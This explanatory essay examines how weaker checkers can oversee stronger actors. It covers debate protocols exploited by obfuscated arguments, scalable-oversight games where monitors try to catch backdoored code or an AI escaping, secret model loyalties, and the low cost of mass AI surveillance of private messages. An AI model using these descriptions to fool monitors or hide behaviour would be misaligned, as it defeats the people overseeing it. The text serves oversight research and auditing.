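Writing out every step of an argument takes a lot of compute, so it would be better if the debaters could examine only the disputed part. But a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose he claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but his opponent can't identify it without factoring the number, which is practically impossible. The honest debater therefore loses despite knowing that the argument is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments came up naturally in experiments with debate.

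Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate. The prover still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but the estimator only has to estimate the probability that each is true. The prover scores only by showing that an estimate is wrong and in which direction. Suppose there are ten smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

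An honest estimator needs more compute than the dishonest prover. The paper gives an upper bound on how much more, which grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. That factor is 128 for two claims, about 160,000 for five, and over ten billion for ten. The bound also grows as the estimator tries to leave the prover a smaller advantage. The paper calls the estimator's effort comparable to the prover's because it assumes that q stays small, and a real estimator may need far less compute than the upper bound. But a checker with a thousandth of the aggressor's compute can't rely on this protocol if the aggressor puts all of his compute into a single argument.

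In doubly-efficient debate, the checker can have less compute than the aggressor, but he has to write out his whole argument. Prover-estimator debate allows shorter arguments, but the checker needs at least as much compute as the aggressor uses for his.

Prover-estimator debate can also reject true claims if the argument for them is fragile. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so small errors hardly matter. If only 50.5% were favorable, errors in about 1% of those would be enough, and the protocol would probably reject the claim even if it was true. A claim that wrongful removals decided an election would have the same problem if the opposition lost by a handful of votes.

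### What happens when the overseer is weaker

These results are theorems about idealized debaters and judges, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested real language models in four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two opposing debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for hidden malicious behavior in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping a fictional company.

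Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work as in chess, and a 400-point gap means that voters prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher. The trusted model may work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model that then checks a stronger one, and so on. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated success rate is 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates generally fall as the gap widens.

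The Debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations from curves fitted to single games, since nobody ran the full chain of stages. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer.

The individual games are a little more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers barely got past a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but they were no better at hiding them. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. In theory, the judge can be very weak because she checks only one narrow point, but in the experiment she had to weigh three rounds of argument without seeing the article the question was about. This suggests that a court or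 committee shouldn't count on debate to make up for its own lack of understanding, unless the debate ends in a fact it can look up.

These ratings measure capability, and a gap of 400 points doesn't correspond to any fixed compute ratio.

### When checking is the hard part

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who expect checking to be easier than solving rely on the wrong examples, such as equations and passwords. These belong to a class of problems that mathematicians define by how easy the solutions are to check. Checking is easier than solving within that class, but that doesn't show that it is easier in general. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no general method can decide whether any given program will stop.

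In the discussion below the post, one commenter objects that this rarely matters in practice. If you ask someone for a program that stops and can't tell whether theirs does, you can send it back and ask for a clearer one. That works with a contractor, but the campaigner can't send the ministry's files back and ask for clearer ones. She can do so only if the law puts the burden of proof on the ministry, so that a confusing file counts against it. For example, the law could make every removal void unless the ministry documents a lawful reason for it.

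Another commenter notes that most websites already work this way. It's hard to verify that raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, is harmless, so sites let users post only in a simpler format that can't do much damage. A parliament could similarly refuse to buy robot soldiers unless their command rules come in a form that outsiders can read. This shifts the work of checking to the side with more compute.

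Wentworth's defenders in the discussion say that checking looks easy only because nobody expects it to catch everything. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because the reviewer is allowed to miss some errors. But when an adversary is looking for whatever the checker overlooks, she has to consider every place he could hide something, while he needs only one. The objector accepts this but replies that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. One example the objector gives is the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after someone had explained them.

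The defenders reply that the lack of known examples proves little, because people wouldn't notice when they had failed to recognize a flaw. They also point out that juries can be unreliable even after a lawyer has explained what is wrong with the other side's case. For software, the contest seems to be better evidence, because anyone can run the code and see whether the attack works, while a jury has no such test. Both sides could agree that finding a hidden flaw may take a great deal of compute but confirming it usually takes little. This suits checkers who work together, since one well-equipped laboratory could search for flaws and a hundred newsrooms could confirm what it found.

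Proving that something is absent is harder than proving that it is present. One name is enough to prove that the ministry wrongly removed an eligible voter, but proving that it removed none means checking every name it removed. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* makes the same point about equations, where anyone can show that a solution exists by producing one, but only some problems come with a certificate that no solution exists. The results for prover-estimator debate cover only questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that somebody can check. It isn't clear that "Does this plan contain a hidden message?" is such a question.

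Checks are therefore better at exposing a guilty government than at clearing an innocent one. An aggressor can exploit this by accusing his critics of the same abuse, since they'll find it as hard to prove their innocence as he does.

### Cheap output and scarce checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread to the whole economy. In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as compute does, but verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The most dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because companies profit from handing them to AI while everyone else bears much of the risk. The supply of checkers may also shrink, since people learn to judge work by doing the junior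 jobs that AI is replacing.

This is a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on humans continuing to do the verification. Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering, argues that machines rather than people should check the work of machines, because a human reviewer can't keep up with a machine that writes in seconds what a programmer writes in a day. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the two systems may share the same blind spots. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's comparison with the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people didn't fully understand at the time.

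Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have similar worries about using AI to do safety research. In a paper that Clark summarizes in *Import AI 459*, they expect errors in such work to be harder to spot than human errors, because AI systems learn to produce what humans approve of, make mistakes that people don't anticipate, and produce results that are more alike than those of separate human teams. A program like Lean avoids the problem because it checks each step by fixed rules. A language model that reads removal files doesn't avoid it, and if the checker rents the model from the aggressor, the aggressor may have given it blind spots on purpose.

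The aggressor has this problem too. A leader who replaces thousands of officials with AI systems has to know that the systems are doing what he wants, and he has even fewer people he can ask to check them. But he can probably tolerate more mistakes than a checker can. If his systems strike off some of his own supporters by accident, he still benefits overall, whereas a newspaper that publishes one false accusation may lose its readers' trust.

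He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each completed. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them. The company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

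The company coped mainly by having AI do the checking. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end. Throughout, they approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

So far this doesn't seem to have harmed the company. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow up AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

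As far as the study shows, nobody at the company was trying to get anything past the reviewers, but a chief executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into his company's AI would be. Engineers who read one another's code are among the few people who could notice. By April 2026, about four in five changes at this company went through without a written comment from any of them, and nobody had to remove this check on purpose. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of which code people no longer read. If a company builds AI systems for an army, someone outside it should probably see that record.

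## How much capability a small compute budget buys

An outsider who gets that record will probably have an AI model read it, and what the model finds depends partly on how long she can afford to run it. Models do better on many tasks when they use more compute, which researchers call test-time scaling. They usually measure this compute in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Plotting a model's score against the tokens it uses gives a curve, and a checker with little compute needs to know how steep that curve is where her money runs out.

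### A thousand times the compute

On many tests the curve is close to a straight line if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each step along it multiplies the spending by ten. The score s for compute x is then

s = α + β·log₁₀(x)

where β is the number of points that each tenfold increase in spending adds. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such charts make progress look better than it is, because a steady rise in the score takes exponentially rising costs. Running a model thousands of times on the same problem and keeping the best answer also produces a straight line, so the line doesn't show that a model is using the extra compute cleverly. It also has to bend eventually on a test that ends at 100%. Ord's examples look straight between about 20% and 80% and flatten after that.

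Diminishing returns help the side with less compute. Suppose the aggressor and the checker run the same model, but the checker spends x on the task and the aggressor spends 1,000x. The checker scores α + β·log₁₀(x), and the aggressor scores α + β·log₁₀(1000x), which equals α + β·log₁₀(x) + 3β. The aggressor is therefore ahead by 3β, whatever the checker spends. If β is 5 points, a thousandfold advantage in compute raises the score by 15 points.

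Those 15 points may matter a lot or not at all, depending on the task. If the task is to notice that a leaked contract pays the minister's brother, any competent reader passes. The aggressor gains nothing by spending a thousand times more compute on it, because both sides are past the threshold where the straight line stops applying. Searching an opponent's network for security holes has no such threshold, because there may always be another hole to find, so the aggressor keeps his 3β advantage.

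### What the UK's tests found

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured these curves on seven tests. They ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five of the tests, and took results for the other two, both hacking tests, from earlier work. They gave each model 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main tests, far more than most evaluations allow. The model summarized its earlier work when its memory filled up, and it could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

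The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators commonly use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. Dividing that gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives a rough estimate of β.

| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Rough β | 3β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
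| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 19 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 28 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 35 |

The value of a thousandfold advantage therefore ranges from almost nothing to a third of the scale. These numbers are rough because the FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems, with a margin of error nearly as wide as the gain, and the TerminalBench figure extrapolates from a 1.4-fold increase in spending to a thousandfold one. β also changes along the curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, so most of the gain on those tests comes at budgets below those in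 the table. A checker with only 1 million tokens is still on the steep part of the curve and would lose more than the last column shows.

Every model stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, as it would on a task with a threshold, but the models hadn't mastered it. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget across ten separate attempts and counted only the best one, the average on a pass-or-fail version of the score rose from 50% to 78%. Extra compute could produce better answers, but only someone who could reliably pick the best one would benefit.

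This is another example of the asymmetry of verification. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. AISI concludes that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. So of the ways an aggressor might use a large compute budget, hacking probably benefits most, because a break-in either works or fails. The campaigner who wants to know why the ministry removed certain voters gets no such feedback, and neither does a ministry that uses a thousand times as much compute on the same question.

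The gap grows faster if we measure the length of tasks a model can complete. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best current models, this rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so twenty times the compute lets a model complete tasks seven times as long. If that pattern continued, a thousandfold compute advantage would let a model complete tasks about 90 times as long, although two budgets are weak evidence for this.

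Long tasks also require a minimum number of tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. A checker with fewer tokens than that would be left with an unfinished task. But even at $10 per million tokens, 30 million tokens cost only $300. A small newsroom could pay that for a story it cared about, but it couldn't pay for a hundred thousand such tasks.

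Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why these bills are rising. Models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may spend more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second reason leaves a checker worse off than before AI.

Newer models also turn extra compute into larger gains. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. In AISI's hacking tests, the frontier advanced about 60% faster over the past year when models had 50 million tokens per task than when they had 2.5 million. So even if both sides always have the same model, the aggressor's advantage from running it longer may grow with each generation.

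### Models that improve beyond their training

James Tillman of Forethought argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026) that early reasoning models didn't benefit from compute on a task beyond about the amount they had used per task in training. A model trained to think for up to 100,000 tokens wouldn't do better with a million. Some recent models keep improving with more compute well past that limit, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

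Tillman's clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues, who trained a small model on math problems in two ways. One version worked in a single stretch of up to 24,000 tokens. The other wrote 8,000 tokens, deleted all but the last 4,000, and continued from there, up to five times per problem. When the researchers allowed more tokens after training, the first version's score leveled off at about 30% near its training limit. The second was still improving at 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%. Tillman thinks this is because a model that has learned to continue from a short summary of its own work can do so any number of times.

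Tillman thinks the leading companies reached this point around the end of 2025, at least in some fields. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still improving its copy of an existing computer program at the end of a billion-token budget, whereas its predecessors had imagined deadlines that didn't exist. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, because these companies don't publish how much compute they spend per task in training. Some of it also points the other way, since the research group METR found that summarizing and continuing didn't lengthen the tasks that an OpenAI model from November 2025 could complete.

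A fixed limit gave a checker some protection, because an aggressor could run more copies but couldn't get a much better answer to a single question than anyone else who could reach the limit. If the limit has risen by a factor of 100 or 1,000, the aggressor can get a much better answer than a checker who can't reach the new limit. Tillman expects companies to spend millions of dollars on one task when being first is worth it, especially to find better AI algorithms, even if the next generation of models could do the task for a tenth or a thousandth of the price. He also expects the limit to rise most where a model can measure its progress, as in mathematics or hacking.

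More agents may help less than more thinking. OpenAI put about 10,000 cooperating agents on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids. Noam Brown, a researcher there, attributes little of their success to the size of the group. Tillman still thinks groups of agents will extend the limit, because one agent that thinks for months is too slow to be useful.

A checker who can't train a model can use test-time compute to make up some of the difference in capability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on three science and mathematics tests, models that reason before answering did as well as non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute. The aggressor's model can reason too, so this helps the checker reach a given level of capability but doesn't close the gap between them.

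### Will cheaply trained models catch up?

A checker who relies on open weights depends on what less wealthy developers can train. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that their models will eventually come close to the best ones. The argument rests on a well-supported rule about training. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls with training compute C as

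L = A·C^(−k) + L₀

where L₀ is a floor that no model can get below and k is about 0.155. Because k is small, each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases the budget 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute 2.8 times as effective. So the poor developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the rich one's about 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

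A·C₀^(−k) · (3.9^(−kt) − 14^(−kt))

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start. The difference is zero at first, since both developers have the same budget, and it returns to zero in the long run because both terms shrink toward zero. With the paper's numbers, it peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the rich developer is by then spending around $340 million and the other still $1,000.

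The timing of the peak depends heavily on k. With an older estimate of k, 0.057, the peak is about ten years away. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the gap is wide a "governance window" because regulators then have only a few companies to watch, but they add that small groups can accumulate power during it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Among commercial models, the gap between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk a great deal by 2025. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared open models of different sizes, the large ones' lead seemed to stay constant or grow. They also warn that their argument assumes models learn a fixed body of human text, and may fail for models that learn by trial and error or in contests where each side looks for situations the other hasn't seen.

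Some of the same researchers later concluded that the answer depends on what you measure. As mentioned earlier, Fogelson and colleagues proved that the gap closes on any score with an upper limit, and accuracy has one. But suppose what matters is orders of magnitude of error, or how many nines there are in 99.9%. When errors are rare, the error rate ε falls roughly in proportion to C^(−k), so

log₁₀(1/ε) = k·log₁₀(C) + constant

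This is the straight line from the test-time curves, with k in place of β, and it has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that a score without a limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, and this one grows faster. The rich developer's lead in nines keeps growing as long as its budget grows exponentially.

Both sides can therefore be right about the same pair of models. With k at 0.155, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, and a thousandfold compute advantage cuts errors only about threefold. Suppose the checker's model misreads 1% of files and the aggressor's, with a thousand times the training compute, misreads 0.34%. The two models are nearly equally accurate when reading files one at a time. But if they make mistakes at the same rates on each step of a 300-step plan, and any mistake makes the plan fail, the checker's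 model succeeds about 5% of the time and the aggressor's about 36%.

That difference favors the checker if her work is many short, separate reading tasks and the aggressor's is long plans that have to go right from start to finish. A newspaper that can't tolerate one false accusation in ten thousand files also needs the extra reliability, unless a person confirms each finding before publication.

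Data on the length of tasks that models can complete show the same split. Fogelson and colleagues projected that if low-budget developers follow the frontier's past trend more slowly, the frontier's lead in task length keeps growing, while its lead in the chance of finishing a four-minute, one-hour or four-hour task widens for a while and then closes. They leave open what happens when the richer side keeps the compute per task fixed and does more tasks, as in Forethought's scenarios with millions of copies. Then diminishing returns don't help the checker, because the thousandth file takes as much compute to read as the first and is as useful to whoever reads it.

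### Cheaper models, and how far behind they are

The price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Gundlach and colleagues use a ninefold fall per year, the slowest of Epoch AI's estimates, compared with the average of about thirteenfold mentioned earlier. At those rates, a task that costs a thousand times too much today would be affordable in about three years. Ord expected slower progress. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle, when an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year and estimated that the gap would take around five years to close, but it closed in less than two. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The price of reading removal files may not fall as fast,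 because developers work hard on famous tests and OpenAI had tuned o3 for this one.

Meanwhile, staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. The largest developers have more than tripled their training budgets each year, and the hardest test-time tasks now take a billion tokens. A checker should therefore separate urgent work from work that can wait. If the campaigner keeps a complete copy of the ministry's records, she can run next year's model on them for perhaps a tenth of the cost, which may still be in time for a prosecution but not for the election. An aggressor planning a coup gains less from waiting, because his opponents' models get cheaper too.

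Open-weight models let her benefit from falling prices without depending on the company that sells the best model. In a 2026 comparison of hacking ability, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Fogelson and colleagues similarly estimate that open models in general often lag closed ones by less than a year.

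In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the frontier's effective training compute grows about 14-fold a year, so an AI model four to seven months behind the frontier was trained with between half and a fifth as much. A newsroom with an open model is therefore much closer to the ministry in model quality than in the number of copies it can run, since the ministry might run 1,000 times as many or more.

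The lag could still be long enough to matter. AISI compared released models, and an aggressor inside a company could be using a better, unreleased one. If AI speeds up AI research, the frontier may also move further in six months than it does now. Open models exist only because a few well-funded developers choose to publish them. Both of the models AISI named come from Chinese companies, and a critic of the Chinese government might reasonably worry that they have a secret loyalty, which can be hidden even in a model with open weights.

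### The price of reading everyone's messages

Falling prices help the aggressor too, most of all with tasks that used to need too many people. Consider a government that wants to read every private message in a country of 100 million people. If each person sends 50 messages a day and each message is 50 tokens long, that makes

100,000,000 × 50 × 50 = 2.5 × 10¹¹ tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, reading all of it costs $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. That's nine cents per person.

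The cheap commercial models that Gundlach and colleagues studied in 2025 cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, which would make the bill $125,000 to $250,000 a day. If prices have since fallen ninefold a year, equally good models now cost less than $0.10 per million tokens, so the lower estimate is probably better for simple reading. That estimate covers only the tokens the model reads. Having the model write a verdict on every message would add to the bill, especially since companies usually charge more for output. But even $250,000 a day is about $90 million a year, which most governments could afford.

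Reading five billion messages a day would take about 870,000 people, each working eight hours a day and spending five seconds per message, and any of them might refuse, leak or warn a friend. Assuming prices have fallen thirteenfold each year, using AI instead would have cost about $55 million a day three years ago, if a good enough model had existed.

A first reading would also produce many false alarms. If the model wrongly flags one message in a thousand, that is five million false alarms a day, too many for any police force to follow up. The government could have a better model examine each flagged message in context. At 5,000 tokens per message and $10 per million tokens, a hundred times the per-token price of the first reading, this second step costs $250,000 a day. A government without a frontier model could rent one or use an open model that is good enough.

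Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, which developers with small budgets eventually reach too. Reading private messages for signs of dissent is probably one of them. The aggressor needs only access to the messages and a model that understands ordinary conversation, not a high compute ratio. A checker with the same model can't read his messages, because they aren't on her servers. She may eventually get some of them from a leak, and searching those would take little compute, but he can read hers every day. Cheaper compute lets more governments afford this surveillance without giving their critics an equivalent ability. Whether a government can do it therefore depends mostly on whether phone companies and messaging services hand over the text, or encrypt it so that they can't.

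## Auditing decision systems from outside

Even a government that can't read its citizens' messages has tax, benefit and police records on nearly everyone. Software can use those records to choose whom to investigate, detain or cut off from payments, and whoever controls the software can turn it against particular groups. An outsider can test such a system without building one like it, because she only needs to find out how it treats different people. She can do that in four ways.

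| Method | Access she needs | Compute she uses |
|---|---|---|
| Collect past decisions through records requests | An open-records law and an agency that obeys it | A laptop |
| Send in test cases that differ in one respect | Black-box access, meaning that she can send inputs and see outputs | One run of the system per case, usually on the owner's machines |
| Ask volunteers to share what the system showed them or decided about them | People who know that the system affected them and can copy their own data | A laptop, plus a language model if there is a lot of text to read |
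| Run a copy of the model | The model file, and realistic data to put through it | As much as the owner uses per case, which for simple scoring software is almost nothing |

### How many cases it takes

To show that the ministry targeted the opposition, the campaigner has to compare removal rates in two groups, and two random samples will differ a little even if the ministry treated everyone alike. If the average removal rate is p and she checks n people in each group, the difference between their rates will typically vary by about √(2p(1 − p)/n) through chance. Statisticians call this the standard error.

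By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a gap that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The true gap d then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the misses). Solving for n and rounding gives

n ≈ 16·p(1 − p)/d² per group

Suppose the ministry struck off 10% of the governing party's supporters and 15% of the opposition's. The average rate is 0.125 and the gap is 0.05, so the required sample size is 16 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 0.05², or 700 people per group.

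| Rates in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 23% and 45% | 75 |
| 10% and 15% | 700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,900 |
| 10% and 11% | 15,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,400 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 166,000 |

As with the formula for detecting rare abuses, the required sample doesn't depend on the length of the register. At six minutes per name, one AI copy can check 1,400 people in 140 hours. A ministry can force a larger check by discriminating less, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. But even the check in the last row would take only about four copies running for a year, and a gap that small deprives the opposition of one voter in a thousand.

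She also needs a larger sample if she tests many characteristics. At a 5% risk of false alarm, about one in 20 harmless characteristics will show a gap by chance. She can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one, which for 20 characteristics raises the sample from 700 people per group to about 1,300.

### Comparing past decisions

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica tested COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores from before trial, when judges decide whom to release, and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records they had downloaded. They found errors in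 3.75% of 400 randomly chosen cases. They then worked out whom the police had arrested again within two years.

ProPublica found that 45% of black defendants with no new arrest had a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants with no new arrest. Detecting a gap that wide takes about 75 people per group, and ProPublica had about 1,800 black and 1,500 white defendants. *Predicting Crime*, an online case study, repeats the calculation with a 7,214-row file that ProPublica published, and anyone can do the same on a laptop. Getting the records and matching them was harder than the calculation.

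ProPublica reported that Northpointe rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. ProPublica's own tables partly support the company. Among defendants with a medium or high score, police rearrested 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants, so a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups.

Both numbers can be right because of how they relate to each other. Let b be the share of a group whom police rearrest, v the share of flagged people whom they rearrest, and s the share of rearrested people whom the software had flagged. Then

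false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × s

In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. Suppose the software had matched its overall averages for both groups, so that 61% of the people it flagged were rearrested and it flagged 62.6% of those who were rearrested. Its false positive rates would still have been 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones, so the different rearrest rates account for about three quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The gap may still be harmful, since an arrest isn't proof of a crime and police may arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. No amount of compute can settle which measure of fairness is right, so an aggressor with a biased system can look for one on which it seems fair, unless the law names the measure before anyone runs the audit.

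### Sending in test cases

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They suspected that companies were testing such programs mostly on light-skinned people, who made up about 80% and 86% of the faces in two standard test sets. They built their own set from photographs of members of parliament in three European and three African countries, balanced by gender and skin type. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

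Around 20 faces per group would be enough to detect a gap that large, though the formula is rough when one rate is close to zero. Buolamwini and Gebru had to choose which groups to compare before running the test. The disparities were larger for gender and skin type together than for either alone, so an auditor who compared only men with women would have underestimated the problem. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes a follow-up that used the same kind of subgroups to see whether companies had reduced their error gaps. Repeating such a test takes few resources once somebody has built the photo set.

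A test like this doesn't reveal the cause. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the earlier studies hadn't investigated the cause. An auditor can get closer to it with paired inputs, such as two benefit applications that are identical except that one lists membership in an opposition party. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair with different outcomes proves that membership can affect the decision, and she needs more pairs only to learn how often it does.

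### Running a copy of the model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners obtained the model, the code that built it and its training data.

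The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, languages and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a score. To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman, and compared each person's two scores. They did this for all 315 inputs.

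They found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the top tenth, and people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When they changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to land there as a single Dutch man. Parents made up 1.7 times their expected share of the top tenth in the real data, but turning everyone in the copies into a parent of one child raised that share only 1.09 times, so most of the difference came from other things that parents have in common.

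None of this took much compute. Scoring one person means answering at most 4,500 simple questions, and the training data covered roughly 12,700 people. Scoring two copies of each person's data for each of 315 inputs takes about 36 billion questions, which a laptop can process in minutes. If an agency used a large language model instead, each score would cost more. At $10 per million tokens, processing 10,000 tokens per person costs ten cents, so scoring 1,400 people once costs $140. The scores might vary from run to run, and averaging ten runs would raise the cost to $1,400.

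Basic facts about government algorithms are hard to obtain (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Lighthouse Reports (2023) took two years to get access, making more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries and paying fees in places such as Ireland. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but it sent charts in a web file whose source code accidentally contained the data.

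The journalists never got the outcomes of past investigations, so they could show who got high scores but not whether the model made more mistakes about some groups, as ProPublica had done. Their data was also unrepresentative. About half of the people in it had broken some rule, against about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The journalists published in 2023, too late to protect anyone from this model, because Rotterdam had suspended it in 2021 after government-backed outside auditors raised concerns. The city accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had given similar results. It also admitted that it had never used a script for detecting bias that was in its code.

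Some decision systems are so simple that there is hardly a model to obtain. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes another Dutch fraud score, which more than a hundred municipalities used over two decades. It consisted of a spreadsheet and a script, and the journalists reconstructed its calculations.

### An audit that the city ran itself

Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, tried to make it fair, and gave journalists the documents as soon as they asked. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes how the two sides dealt with data protection law. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real records and shared only the totals. This let the journalists compare error rates for eight groups without seeing anyone's file.

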